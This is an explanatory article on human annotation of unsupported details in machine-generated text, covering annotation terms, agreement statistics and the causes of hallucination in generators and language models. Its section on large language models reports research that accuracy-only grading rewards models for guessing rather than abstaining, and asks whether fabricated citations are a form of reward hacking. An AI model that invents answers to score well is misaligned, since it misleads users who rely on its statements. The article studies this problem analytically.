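# Counting Unsupported Details in Machine-Generated Text by Human Annotation

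## What is counted, and the terms needed to follow it

Counting unsupported details measures how far a machine-written text strays from the information it was supposed to convey. People called annotators read each sentence beside the material the machine worked from and count the pieces of information that are not stated or implied in that material. The texts come from neural text generators, programs that write one word at a time. These programs use a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on example texts. At each step, the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program picks one, appends it and repeats. Today's chatbots work this way, and so did the much smaller systems that wrote up basketball games from tables of statistics in 2017.

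These programs write fluently, meaning that their sentences are natural and grammatical, whether or not they are right. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, observe that text with invented content still seems natural and well grounded, and that readers find it hard to catch at first glance. Somebody therefore has to check the text against the source material.

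### The source and the tasks

The source of a generated text is the input it is supposed to convey. In data-to-text generation, the source is structured data, such as a table of game statistics or weather readings, which the generator has to turn into prose. In summarisation, it is a document, often a news article, which the generator has to condense. A third task starts from a meaning representation, a short formal list of what the sentence must express. One example in the survey by Ji and colleagues lists a hotel's name, Pickwick Hotel, and its price range, moderate. A generator that gives the price range as high contradicts the list, while one that places the hotel in San Diego adds a detail the list doesn't contain.

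Counting is practical in all of these tasks because the annotator has all the evidence at hand. An open question to a chatbot comes with no document to check the answer against. Readers also tolerate little invention in tasks such as match reports and summaries. Ji and colleagues find more tolerance for it in conversational systems, which have to keep users engaged as well as be accurate.

### Supported, contradicted and added details

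In an invented example, a generator is given a small table about a basketball game. The table shows that the Rivers beat the Hawks 98–91 and that Adams of the Rivers had 20 points and 5 rebounds. The generator writes: "Adams scored 22 points and took 5 rebounds as the Rivers beat the injury-hit Hawks 98–91 before a sold-out crowd." To check this fluent sentence, an annotator can split it into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and look for each one in the table.

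| Fact in the generated sentence | What the table gives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adams scored 22 points | 20 points | Contradicted |
| Adams took 5 rebounds | 5 rebounds | Supported |
| The Rivers beat the Hawks | A Rivers win | Supported |
| The score was 98–91 | 98–91 | Supported |
| The Hawks had injured players | Nothing on injuries | Added |
| The game was sold out | Nothing on attendance | Added |

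Three of the six facts are unsupported. The 22 points are a contradicted detail because they conflict with the table. The injuries and the sold-out crowd are added details because the table neither confirms them nor rules them out. Much of the literature calls contradicted content "intrinsic" and added content "extrinsic". Ji and colleagues give a basketball example with one of each. Their table lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses, but the generated report gives 18 and 4, which is intrinsic. The report also adds that Houston has won six of its last seven games, which is extrinsic because the table has no information about this.

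The verdicts in the Adams sentence are easy. Real texts also contain details that an annotator can only infer, and people disagree about how much inference still counts as support. For example, they may disagree about whether a score of 98–91 supports calling a game close.

None of these verdicts settles what happened in the arena. A text is faithful if it contains nothing that the source does not support, and factual if what it asserts is true in the world. A text can have either property without the other. If the game really was sold out, that detail is factual but unsupported. If the scorekeeper missed a basket and Adams did score 22, the generator contradicted its source but was right, presumably by luck. Qi, He and Yuan (2024) call the two properties "source faithfulness" and "world factuality" in *Can We Catch the Elephant?*, and illustrate them with a news passage that misnames a Taylor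 Swift album as *1988*. A summary that gives the correct title, *1989*, is factual but unfaithful, while one that copies the mistake is faithful but not factual.

Annotators check generated details against the source partly for convenience, even though this can mean marking down a generator for correcting an error. An annotator can look up a rebound total in seconds, while the attendance at a particular game may take an afternoon to establish. Qi and colleagues point out more generally that world knowledge has no boundary, and nobody can collect all of it for an evaluator to consult. Readers also have no safe way to judge added details. Ji and colleagues grant that some are true and useful background, but someone who has only the generated report cannot tell these from the false ones. Most researchers therefore treat added details with caution, even where some turn out to be correct.

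Researchers don't always use these terms as defined above. Some take the source itself as the standard of fact, so they use "factual" to mean what "faithful" means here.

### The word "hallucination"

Unsupported content is usually called hallucination, but the word has several meanings, so it is a poor guide to what a given study counted. Computer vision researchers used it first, as a favourable term for techniques that fill in missing detail in an image. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its use in text generation back to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any part of a summary that the source document does not support, whether or not it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020)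 uses the word in this sense and reports that annotators found substantial amounts of such content in the summaries of every system examined. As chatbots spread, many writers began to use the word for any fluent but false statement about the world, even with no source document to compare it with.

Liu and colleagues propose their own definition of hallucination. An evaluator first chooses a reference, which may be a document, a database or the state of the real world, and then labels each claim in the text as true, false or unknown against that reference. The text contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false, but an unknown claim alone does not count as one.

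These definitions give different totals for the Adams sentence. In the old translation sense, it contains no hallucination because it is plainly about the right game. In the summarisation sense, it contains three. By the definition of Liu and colleagues, with the table as the reference, only the 22 points are false; the injuries and the crowd are unknown, unless the evaluator also stipulates that whatever the table leaves out did not happen. Without that stipulation, correcting 22 to 20 would leave no hallucinations by this definition, though both invented details would remain. A researcher who cared only about added details would count two. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "hallucinations" alone whether a reported drop from one system to the next reflects more accurate figures, fewer invented details or both.

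Attempts to settle the definition of hallucination have mostly produced more definitions. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) reports 333 records from 2013 to 2023 that define the term or take a definition from a paper they cite. For data-to-text generation, van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) compares the existing classifications of hallucination and omission, offers a synthesis based on logic, and concedes that all current thinking on the subject has limitations. The latest proposal, by Kim, Gal and colleagues in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), reserves the word for confident errors and excludes answers in which the model expresses uncertainty. Their audit of papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also cite evidence that the share of papers offering any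 explicit definition has fallen steadily since 2021. The terms "contradicted" and "added" are clearer about what they include.

### Ratings, counts and marks

An annotator who has compared the Adams sentence with the table can record the result in three ways.

One is a rating, on a scale such as 1 to 5, of how well the sentence conveys the table. Researchers call this quality adequacy. One annotator might give the Adams sentence a 3 because half of it is right, and another might give it a 2 because the most prominent figure is wrong. Researchers often collect a fluency rating too, and the Adams sentence would probably get full marks for fluency. Ratings are quick to give, but a 3 could mean one bad error, several small ones, or a sentence that left out half the table.

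A count is more definite than a rating. An annotator might report three unsupported details, or one contradicted and two added if the instructions ask for the kinds separately. Zero means that the annotator found no unsupported details, while the top of a rating scale has no such plain meaning. Researchers can also compare generators by their average count per sentence.

The annotator can also mark the words themselves, here "22", "injury-hit" and "before a sold-out crowd". Each marked stretch is a span. Marking spans takes more work, but anyone can count them afterwards, and a second person can see what the first objected to. The spans can't be recovered from a count alone, and two annotators who both write down 3 may have different details in mind.

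A plain count gives every unsupported detail the same weight, although some matter more to readers than others. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) describes a system that summarises a consultation between a doctor and a patient. Wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, while wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting would probably have no consequences. In a match report, a wrong points total for Adams matters more than an unsupported mention of a sold-out crowd, at least to readers who follow Adams. The count also leaves out omissions, which are pieces of information the text should have conveyed but did not. "The Rivers beat the Hawks" contains no unsupported details but does not mention Adams, so a generator can improve its count by writing less.

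Automatic scores such as BLEU are much cheaper than human annotation, but they measure how many words and short phrases a generated text shares with a human-written reference text. Writing "22 points" in place of "20 points" therefore barely lowers the score, while a faithful paraphrase can lower it a lot. The reference text may also contain details that the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues collected human judgements of faithfulness and found that measures of textual entailment, which estimate whether one text follows from another, correlated with those judgements better than the standard scores did.

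### Agreement between annotators

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different people, given the same text and instructions, reach similar results. Human judgements are useful as a measurement only if this agreement is high. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) write in *Measuring agreement among several raters* that a rating should ideally depend only on what is being assessed, not on who does the rating.

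The percentage of items on which two annotators give the same answer can mislead badly when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators check the same 100 facts and each marks 5 as unsupported, but they pick entirely different facts. They agree on none of the errors, yet their agreement is 90% because they both marked the other 90 facts as supported. Two people who labeled facts at random, each choosing "supported" 95% of the time and "unsupported" 5% of the time, would do slightly better. Their expected agreement would be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%.

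Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement, the proportion of items with matching answers, and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Aₑ is calculated by multiplying, for each category, the proportion of items that one annotator put in it by the proportion that the other put in it, and then adding the products. The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most agreement beyond chance that is possible. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. For the two annotators with their 100 facts, the result is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which describes their work more fairly than 90% does.

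Artstein and Poesio give a less extreme case in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One uses the two labels 30 and 70 times, the other 40 and 60 times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Even a high kappa shows only that annotators are consistent, since two people can make the same mistake.

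Kappa compares only two annotators, requires both to judge every item, and in its basic form treats all disagreements alike. If one annotator counts 3 unsupported details in a sentence, basic kappa treats a second annotator's count of 4 as the same disagreement as a count of 0. Krippendorff's alpha removes these restrictions. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains how to calculate it for any number of annotators, with missing judgements, and for numbers as well as categories. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so, as with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, social scientists rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8.

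When the data are numbers, alpha weights each disagreement by its size, and the researcher has to choose how to measure size. On an interval scale the weight is the squared difference, so 3 against 4 weighs 1 and 3 against 1 weighs 4. On a ratio scale, which suits quantities with a true zero, the weight depends on the difference relative to the sum of the two values, so 0 against 1 weighs 1 and 4 against 5 weighs only about 0.01. Krippendorff shows how the choice affects alpha using one set of judgements by four observers on twelve items, with seven judgements missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as labels, 0.849 on the interval scale and 0.797 on the ratio scale. There is a case for using the ratio scale for counts of unsupported details, because the step from no error to one usually matters more than the step from four to five. A study's alpha is hard to interpret if readers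 don't know which scale was used.

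## Why neural generators add details the source does not contain

A generator may write "before a sold-out crowd" from a table with no attendance figures because it has learned its training examples well. Each example pairs a source, such as a table of game statistics, with a reference text, such as a journalist's report on the same game. Training adjusts the network to give the reference texts high probability, without checking whether the sources support them.

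### What training rewards

Call the source x and the reference text y, with words y₁ to yₙ. The network gives each word a probability that depends on the source and on the words before it. The log-likelihood of the whole text is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training a neural generator raises the total log-probability it assigns to the words of the reference texts, given their sources. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, trained their generators this way on RotoWire, a corpus they released of about 4,900 professionally written basketball reports, each paired with tables holding about 628 records. The tables affect the total only because the probabilities can depend on them. Giving a higher probability to a word in the reference report therefore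 improves the score whether or not that word is in the tables.

Suppose that 30% of the training reports mention a sold-out crowd, that no table records attendance, and that nothing else in the tables hints at it. The network then has no way to tell which reports will contain the phrase, so it has to give it the same probability, q, every time. If the mention is treated as a single yes-or-no choice, its average contribution to the log-likelihood is

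0.3 log q + 0.7 log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is 0.3/q − 0.7/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.3, so the best-fitting model gives the phrase a probability of 0.3. Its average score, using natural logarithms, is −0.61. A more cautious model with q = 0.01 scores −1.39. The faithful generator, which rules the phrase out altogether, scores worst, because its average falls to minus infinity as soon as one training report mentions a full arena.

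The journalists may have been right about the crowd every time, since they had sources other than the table. The network learns how often they used the phrase but not why. If the tables contain hints, the probability varies with them, perhaps to 0.5 for home teams with winning records and 0.1 for the rest. The generator's guesses are then right more often, but the table still doesn't support them.

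### Reference texts that go beyond their tables

This argument matters only if real reference texts contain such details, and RotoWire's contain many. Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, found that about 40% of the reports' content does not map directly to any record in the tables. Wang also classified the ungrounded sentences in the reports on 30 randomly chosen games.

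| Type of content | Example | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Recent results, career highs | 69 | 43.9% |
| Schedule | The team's next game | 33 | 21.0% |
| Events during the game | A winning shot with one second left | 23 | 14.7% |
| Inference | A player carried the team to victory | 23 | 14.7% |
| Aggregates | Two stars' combined points | 9 | 5.7% |

The 40% somewhat overstates the unsupported content. Two players' combined points can be calculated from a table that lists each player's points, and some of the inferences may be fair readings of the figures. But the other three types make up 125 of the 157 sentences, or 80%, and most of them could not be calculated from the tables. One report that Wang prints says that a player returned after missing 11 games with a knee injury and that Houston had won six of its last seven games. Ji and colleagues use the Houston detail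 as their example of extrinsic hallucination, but a generator that produces it is writing what a journalist wrote.

Mismatches between source and text are also common outside RotoWire. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) note that they occur in almost two thirds of the training examples in WikiBio, which pairs Wikipedia's fact boxes with the openings of their articles. They also cite a finding that generators trained on E2E, a hand-made dataset whose texts keep much closer to their sources, by contrast mostly left information out and seldom added any.

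Wang tested the explanation by trimming the reports, using a set of rules to match the numbers in each report to records in the tables and remove any passage about a player or team if no number in it had a match. In an enlarged version of the corpus, this cut the average report from 334 words to 206. Wang then retrained three existing generators on trimmed reports, with all other settings unchanged. A program extracted facts from the output, each made up of a name, a number and a type of statistic, and Wang measured record precision, the proportion of these facts that agreed with the table. On the test games, record precision rose from 74.8% to 79.9% for one generator, from 87.5% to 91.5% for another and from 91.9% to 93.1% for the third.

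These gains are real but are mostly in copying numbers. Record precision does not cover a detail such as a sold-out crowd, because the extraction program finds no record there to check. Wang's explanation for the improvement is that ungrounded figures in the training reports interfere with learning when and where to copy a value from the table. There is less evidence that trimming reduces added details. Wang read the output of two generators trained on the trimmed corpus and found that about 3% of their sentences were ungrounded, compared with 40% of the content in the original reports. But Wang did not hand-check the same generators trained on untrimmed reports, so the size of the drop is unknown. Trimming also led one generator to produce near-identical summaries, almost all of which declared some team "the superior shooters".

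### Copying the wrong value

Even a generator trained on clean references can contradict its source. To write that Adams scored 20 points, it has to find one cell among hundreds and attach the value to the right name. In a generated report printed by Wiseman and colleagues, the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets have the same record of 38 wins and 26 losses, and the Rockets out-rebound the Rockets 49–49.

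Their experiments show that record precision depends heavily on how the network copies values from the table. They compared two designs that allowed copying. In the "joint" design, the network chose each next word from the table values and its ordinary vocabulary together. In the "conditional" design, it first chose whether to copy, and if so, chose only among the table values. Record precision was 47% with the joint design and 71% with the conditional one. Some of the remaining shortfall is measurement error, since the journalists' own reports scored only 92% when checked by the same extraction program. A program that filled in fixed sentence templates scored 99%.

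Better copying does little to reduce added details. The report that has the Rockets defeating themselves came from the conditional design, the best of the neural systems, and it also claims a victory "in front of their home crowd". Wiseman and colleagues comment that this phrase was presumably likely under the language model, which is the likelihood argument. Wang's hand check is consistent with this. Wang gave one generator the extra training task of putting each number in a report back into the correct cell of an empty table. The share of sentences with wrong claims fell from 11.8% to 8.9%, while the share of ungrounded sentences stayed at about 3%. But the check covered fewer than 250 sentences from each generator, so the three-point fall could be due to chance.

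### Training on correct text, writing from its own

In the log-likelihood formula, the words before each position come from the reference text, so during training the network always continues a sentence that a person wrote. When it generates, it continues its own words, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. For example, if the network has written "before a", the most likely continuation may be "sold-out crowd" regardless of what the table contains, and the training data has no examples of recovering from such a start.

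The best test comes from machine translation. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English systems on medical texts and tested them on legal texts, software manuals, subtitles and the Koran. Annotators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the original. For example, a Koran verse against listening to those who deny the truth came out as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets.

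Wang and Sennrich then continued the training with a method that has no exposure bias, minimum risk training. The network produces several candidate translations of its own, here four, and a formula scores how far each one, ỹ, departs from the human translation y. Training lowers the expected departure,

Σ P(ỹ | x) Δ(ỹ, y)

so the network learns from texts that it generated itself. On the unfamiliar material, hallucinations fell from 35% of translations to 29% in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in another, a relative reduction of up to 21%. On medical texts the rate had been only 1–2% to begin with.

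Exposure bias therefore explains part of the problem, at least when the input is unfamiliar, but most hallucinations remained after it was removed. Even that partial explanation is uncertain, because minimum risk training also changes the training objective from matching each word to matching the whole sentence. Wang and Sennrich acknowledge that other researchers think the importance of accumulating errors has been overstated. However, they have direct evidence of the mechanism from comparing the probabilities that the ordinary system gave to correct translations and to unrelated sentences of the same length. The correct translations had clearly higher probabilities for the first few words but hardly higher ones after that, so the later probabilities did not steer a translation that had started wrongly back towards the source.

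### Choosing among the probabilities

Decoding means picking words from the network's probabilities, and the method a program uses can change how often an unsupported detail appears. If the program samples words in proportion to their probabilities, it mentions the sold-out crowd in 30% of reports. If it always picks the most likely option, it never mentions the crowd when a full stop has the other 70%. But if seven other endings have 10% each, the crowd is the most likely ending and appears in every report, more than three times as often as in the training texts.

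Many systems use beam search, which keeps several partial sentences in play and finally picks the one with the highest overall probability. A wider search finds more probable sentences, but these are not necessarily more faithful to the source. In Wang and Sennrich's tests on unfamiliar material, widening the search from one candidate to 4 and then to 50 raised the share of hallucinations from 28% to 35% and 37% in one version of the system, and from 27% to 33% and 39% in the other. Their probability measurements suggest that an unrelated sentence begins with improbable words and continues with more probable ones, so a narrow search discards it early, while a wide search keeps it long enough for it to end up with the highest overall probability.

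Basketball reports show no such steady pattern. When Wiseman and colleagues increased the number of candidates from one to five, record precision rose for two of their four neural systems, fell clearly for another and barely changed for the fourth. Their best system's precision rose from 69% to 71%, but its reports also contained more records, so the average report contained more wrong ones.

### Large language models and the pressure to guess

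These older experiments used small systems that learned one task from one collection of examples. A current language model first learns to predict the words of a very large body of text (pretraining), then goes through post-training, which makes it follow instructions and corrects some of its faults. Few users train it on pairs of tables and reports before asking for a summary. The likelihood argument still applies to pretraining, though, and the training text presumably includes many match reports by writers who knew more than the box score.

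The best-known recent account is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates. They explain such errors in two parts, one covering pretraining and the other what comes after it.

The part on pretraining compares writing with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

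err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, errᵢᵢᵥ is the proportion of test statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

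The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of misjudgement. An error that passes as valid has a probability above 1/|E| of being written, but it makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. A valid statement misjudged as an error has too little probability, and a calibrated model must then have put the missing probability on other statements below the threshold, nearly all of them errors. Training on log-likelihood tends to produce calibrated models. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability overall, rescaling would improve its score, just as moving q towards 0.3 does in the crowd example.

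Birthdays illustrate the bound. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. It is right about the wrong dates but wrong about the true one, so errᵢᵢᵥ is one half. With δ at zero, the bound implies an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is consistent with a model that picks a date at random and is wrong 364 times in 365.

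Models also tend to make errors about facts that their training text mentions only once. Kalai and colleagues show, under simplified assumptions, that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the proportion of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not account for prompts or for the answer "I don't know".

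Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't done so reliably because most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined graded this way. They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering beats abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%.

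The *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment with four frontier models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% but also correct answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the same procedure raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The experiment shows that common grading favours guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in existing models came from developers trying to raise such scores.

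### How much carries over when the source is present

The birthday results concern recall, so they help explain why a model with no document to consult invents a date, but not why it gets a points total wrong when given the table. The general bound covers prompts, including tables. However, if the model can reliably judge validity by comparing the text with the table, errᵢᵢᵥ is close to zero and the bound no longer implies any errors. The theorem also assumes training text without errors. Kalai and colleagues mention only informally that models may reproduce faults in the training text, which was the main problem in RotoWire.

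Their framework does cover some outputs that contradict the source. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. They attribute this to a poor fit between model and task, since the model receives text in chunks, such as "D" and "EEP", rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counted correctly. A wrong sum of two players' points could have a similar cause.

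Even when a model can search or is given documents, a test that gives no credit for abstaining rewards a guess if the documents don't contain the answer. This argument about grading is harder to apply to a match report, because nobody asked about the crowd and a generator can abstain by leaving it out. The benchmarks in the survey mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, so they give little direct evidence about incentives in summarising a table. Kalai and colleagues also treat a long text with one falsehood and a long text with ten as the same error, though they grant that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods.

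*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the incentive account. It argues that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, must always produce a next word and has no internal mechanism for withholding output, so it can only guess. This objection is weak because "I don't know" is also a sequence of words, and models do produce it. In the comparison that Kalai and colleagues cite, GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than the older o4-mini because it often abstained, though its accuracy was slightly lower.

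A more serious objection is that the model may lack the information it needs to know when to abstain. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites factual errors that models make with high internal confidence, and an experiment in which training a model to confess to deliberate safety violations did not lead it to confess to hallucinations. If a model's internal state does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones, a penalty for errors can make it more cautious overall but can't make it drop only the wrong answers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them empirically. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable ones, which would keep the model's ability to retrieve an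 answer nearly constant while changing the honest answer.

### When the supplied text lacks the answer

Some of the most direct recent evidence on this comes from *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten open models, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on answerable and unanswerable questions from three collections. Two of the collections give the model text to work from. In one, the passage is on the right subject but may not contain the answer. In the other, the question needs several documents, and one may be missing. The third collection provides no source text and includes questions with no definite answer.

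Before a model wrote anything, Nguyen and colleagues compared its scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an admission of ignorance. The higher-scoring option matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On average, the models scored answering higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Yet when one answerable question was compared with one unanswerable question, the difference in scores was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to typically about 5% of the network's components. Those in earlier layers made an answer more likely, while those in later layers made it less likely, but often by too little to offset the earlier ones. A small separate program that read the activity of these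 components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did by default.

These models fail partly because they do not make good use of a signal they already contain. However, an accuracy of 81% on pairs is also consistent with the opposing view that the signal is often missing. The task also differs from report writing because each question requires something that the text lacks, whereas no question prompts a generator to add a crowd to a match report.

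*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of models that reason step by step before answering, offers the hypothesis that relevance outweighs evidence. For example, a model might add a sold-out crowd or an injured opponent to a match report because these details are relevant, even if the source does not mention them. The review finds several results compatible with this hypothesis, including evidence that models underuse the text supplied to them, but notes that the studies define relevance and support differently. A rival hypothesis is that rewards favour answering. To test it, the review calls for experiments that randomly assign reward schemes and then measure hallucinations, useful content and needless abstentions on the same items.

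## Deciding whether a detail is supported

Before annotators can count unsupported details, they need a rule for deciding which details the source supports. Most rules start from entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A table that gives Adams 20 points entails that Adams scored more than 15. It doesn't entail that Adams was the game's top scorer unless it also shows that every other player scored fewer points.

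A source document or table supports a detail if it entails the detail, and contradicts it if it entails that the detail is false. If it does neither, the generator has added the detail. Generated text can therefore be vaguer than its source and still be supported, but it can't be more precise. For example, a passage that says the New York subway opened in 1904 supports "in 1904" but not "in late 1904".

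*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) turns entailment into a question that people with no training in logic can answer. Annotators put "according to the document" in front of a sentence and judge whether the result is accurate. Formally, a sentence s, read at a time t, is attributable to a source P if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. The time matters for sentences such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which is true on some dates and false on others. The level of confidence makes the test looser than strict logic, since a hearer may accept a conclusion that is very likely but not certain.

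Entailment is a reasonable approximation of what people mean by faithful, although the evidence from automatic scores is modest. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, entailment scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgements, compared with at most 0.20 for the standard scores. The program that produced the entailment scores was trained on pairs of single sentences, so whole articles were unlike its training data.

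### Arithmetic and inference

Most rules allow an annotator to do simple arithmetic. If a passage gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album to November 1968, it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. Rashkin and colleagues also accept the claim that Albanians are the largest ethnic group in the town of Gjilan, because the table lists the size of each group and anyone can compare the numbers.

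Some sums also need outside knowledge. Another of their examples gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the sentence to check gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The addition is correct, but the annotator has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the sentence refers to the cinema versions. In another example, a table lists numbers beside places in Costa Rica, and the generated caption calls them "seats". Under the instructions, annotators should reject this caption because neither the table nor its description shows what the numbers measure.

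Rounding is harder to judge because the verdict depends on how exact the writer meant to be. A source may give a train's delay as 2 hours and 45 minutes, while a summary gives it as almost 3 hours. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of machine summaries with errors marked by hand, uses this pair as an example of a case that different people would judge differently.

### Common knowledge

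Annotators need some outside knowledge to understand a news article, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know, but it is hard to decide how much to allow. For example, according to one article, the golfer Jack Nicklaus put on his first green jacket in 1963, younger than anyone before him, and received his sixth in 1986. A generated summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who follow golf know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket and would call this a paraphrase, but other readers will find no support for it in the quoted passage.

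*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue against the generic hearer, on the grounds that real annotators differ in culture and expertise and that guidelines rarely specify how much outside knowledge is allowed. Rashkin and colleagues concede much of this. They call the generic hearer a theoretical idealisation, which they approximate in practice with the majority verdict of five annotators, and they let users of their framework decide where to draw the line. But the majority verdicts of five golfers would give a different count for the same summary than those of five people who have never watched golf.

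Researchers and the annotators they hire can disagree about whether a detail is supported. In one study, two of the researchers annotated 50 answers to questions and 50 news summaries, then compared their judgments with those of the hired annotators. Agreement on support between the two groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54 on the answers and 0.61 on the summaries. The hired annotators agreed more with one another, reaching 0.76 and 0.69 on the full sets. Most of the disagreements about support in the answers concerned names. For example, the hired annotators accepted "John Adams" as supported by a passage that mentioned only "adams", but the researchers did not.

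Even a single team can struggle to judge details consistently. Bao and colleagues treat it as harmless for a summary to call *Finding Dory* a film when the source names only its directors and screenwriters. They are stricter with a summary that mentions 77,984 confirmed cases "of the disease", because the source, dated February 2020, mentions confirmed cases across China without specifying a disease. Most readers would infer that the cases are of a disease as easily as they would infer that *Finding Dory* is a film.

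### True details missing from the source

Some added details are true, so annotators need a rule for whether to count them. Maynez and colleagues measured how often added details are true. For each of 500 BBC articles, they collected four one-sentence summaries by neural systems and one by the journalist, who had written it as the article's introduction. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs and marked every span of the summary that the article did not support.

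Maynez and colleagues had each span labelled as intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on where its material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For instance, one summary calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London when the article mentions him only as a candidate. An extrinsic hallucination brings in material that the article lacks. Later writers often equate the two terms with "contradicted" and "added", but an extrinsic detail can also contradict the article. The first name in "Nigel Goldsmith" is extrinsic, even though it conflicts with the article, which is about Zac Goldsmith.

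| Summaries by | With intrinsic spans | With extrinsic spans | With either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neural systems | 17–20% | 63–72% | 73–79% |
| Journalists | 7% | 73% | 77% |

These figures include only summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Agreement was fairly good, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.67 to 0.73. By this rule the journalists did no better than the machines, although their additions were presumably true. Rashkin and colleagues found a wider gap in another news collection. Annotators judged 54% of the understandable human-written summaries fully attributable, compared with 87–99% of the machine-written ones. The most faithful system copied its sentences from the article.

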